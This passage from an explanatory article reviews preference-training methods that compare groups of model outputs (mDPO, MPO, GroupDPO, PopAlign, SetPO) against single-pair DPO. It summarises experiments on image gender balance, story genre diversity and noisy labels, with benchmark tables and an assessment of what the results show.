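If every occupation had the same split, the rarer gender would appear in 6 per cent of the original model's images, 20 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 17 per cent after DPO and 23 per cent after mDPO. Most of the gain therefore came from fine-tuning the model on balanced images. mDPO, which compares groups of images, added 3 percentage points to the fine-tuned model's share, while DPO, which compares single images, reduced it by 3.

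In the third experiment, the preferred group contained stories Llama 3 8B wrote in five requested genres, and the rejected group contained stories the older Llama 2 7B wrote with no genre requested. GPT-4o scored the trained models' stories on 14 yes-or-no questions about quality and identified their genres. A 0 in the last column would mean all five genres were equally common.

| Method | Quality, out of 14 | Genre imbalance |
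|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.57 | 0.170 |
| mDPO, M = 3 | 10.67 | 0.126 |
| mDPO, M = 5 | 11.48 | 0.142 |
| IPO | 10.62 | 0.125 |
| mIPO, M = 3 | 11.19 | 0.094 |
| mIPO, M = 5 | 10.81 | 0.050 |

Every group version beat its single-response counterpart on both measures, but larger groups didn't always do better than smaller ones. Different models wrote the two sets of stories, so the sets differed in quality as well as genre. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing a spread of genres from the benefit of averaging over uneven writing.

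### When every label is right

The fourth experiment tested only quality. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B each gave five responses to every prompt, and Wang and colleagues labelled the larger model's responses as preferred without checking them. The larger model is better on average but not every time, so some labels were wrong. Models trained on groups beat models trained on single pairs, and the advantage mostly grew as the group size, M, rose from 1 to 5.

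The researchers then had GPT-4o label the comparisons for groups of one, two and three, using a fifth of the data. The advantage of larger groups disappeared, apart from a slight improvement for groups of two. When they went back to labelling by source, groups of two and three again beat single pairs. Labels by source gave much worse results than GPT-4o's labels overall, but the gap narrowed as the groups grew.

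So groups helped here by making careless labels more reliable, as expected, since a better source usually wins more often in larger groups. They did not reveal anything about quality that accurate labels on single pairs had missed. This result weakens the general claim that batches are more informative, at least for training that can improve the response to each prompt separately. It doesn't affect the random digit example, because no label on a single pair of digits can be accurate. It also doesn't test Zhang and colleagues' argument about choosing between whole policies when returns are lopsided.

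GPT-4o's labels also contained errors, and GPT-4o judged the trained models too. Using it as the judge probably favoured the models trained on its labels, but that doesn't explain why groups stopped helping, since GPT-4o had also labelled the single pairs.

Labelling responses by source can also work without groups. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to prefer a 3B model's responses to a 1.5B model's, using one pair per prompt and without checking which was better. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an openly documented model, on average across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had used much larger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to score them, and the scoring cost about $10,000. The source-labelled dataset had about 271,000 prompts, so labelling errors may have averaged out across prompts, much as they do within a group.

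### Sorting responses into good and bad sets

Some methods train on sets of responses but judge each response separately. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO), have a reward model score five responses to each prompt, then put the best two in a good set and the worst two in a bad set. The training loss is

−log(sum of e^(βℓ(y)) over the good set / sum of e^(βℓ(y)) over both sets).

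The good set is a list of responses that each scored well, and it could consist of two nearly identical answers, so MPO can't learn a preference for variety from these labels. MPO also sums the exponentials of βℓ over a set, whereas mDPO averages βℓ. If βℓ is 2 and 0 for two good responses, the average is the same as if it were 1 for both, but the sum of the exponentials is 8.4 instead of 5.4. In MPO, a large increase for one good response can therefore count for more than a moderate increase for both.

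Gupta and colleagues prove that the difference between what the model learns from n preferred responses and the true average of acceptable responses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot responses, MPO trained on existing responses raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate to 18.4 per cent, compared with 16.9 for DPO. With newly generated responses and an instruction-tuned model, MPO reached 49.0 per cent and DPO 40.3, but Gupta and colleagues took that DPO figure from another paper, so the larger gap is weaker evidence.

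The best controlled comparison is in *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026), which also used a reward model to sort responses into good and bad sets, then discarded the scores. One of its losses has the same form as mDPO's. The table gives average benchmark scores for models of three sizes.

| Training data and loss | 4B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random good and bad response | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
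| DPO, best and worst response | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Group averages, as in mDPO | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| DPO loss averaged over all pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

Leng and colleagues found that groups beat random single pairs on the two larger models, but no group method did so on the smallest, even though they conclude that groups consistently beat single pairs. Pairing the best response with the worst closed much of the gap, and on the 32B model it did better than comparing group averages. On the 7B model, groups of 8 were large enough to give most of the benefit.

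They attribute the benefit to removing the randomness of picking one pair. Averaging the loss over every pair of a good and a bad response gives the same expected update as using one random pair, but the updates vary less. Here too, the group makes the estimate steadier, and the method doesn't use the group's spread.

### Measuring the spread directly

In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) independently reached the idea of comparing sets while working on image generators. They found that only 6 of 100 images from the prompt "doctor" showed women, and none of 100 from "engineer" did. Two ordinary sets would both have been almost entirely male, giving a judge little reason to prefer either. They therefore built the preferred sets from prompts such as "female engineer" and used a classifier to check the images. Training reduced a measure of gender imbalance from 0.417 to 0.184, while supervised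 fine-tuning on the preferred images reduced it to 0.307. To save computing time, the final method trains on one image at a time, labelled by the set it came from, so it relies on the same pattern as the single pairs of digits.

More recent methods often calculate the spread of a group instead of asking a judge to compare groups. *SetPO* (2026) gives a language model several attempts at a problem and adds a bonus to each attempt's reward, equal to the amount by which the group's diversity would fall without that attempt. If four solutions are nearly identical and a fifth is different, the fifth gets the largest bonus. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards quality and diversity separately, using pairwise preferences for quality and each response's distance in meaning from the centre of its group for diversity.

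Other remedies don't need groups. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) finds that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model reduces variety by favouring majority preferences too strongly, and changes the penalty. For random numbers, an even simpler solution is to ask the model for the probabilities and have a program draw the number. Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned GPT-4o could describe a distribution it couldn't sample from. The mismatch with the target was 0.03 when they asked for the probabilities in one answer, and 0.43 with the best of eight ways of asking for one sample at a time.

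A formula can measure only a kind of variety that someone has defined, such as gender, genre or distance in meaning. People could in principle judge whether a set is varied in ways that matter, but almost nobody has trained a model on such judgements. Wang and colleagues took their labels from the way they had built the groups, or from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues had three people compare each pair of five-image sets, but only to evaluate the finished model. In answer to separate questions, the raters generally found its images fairer and about equal in quality. Neither team measured how much harder it is to judge a set than a single output.
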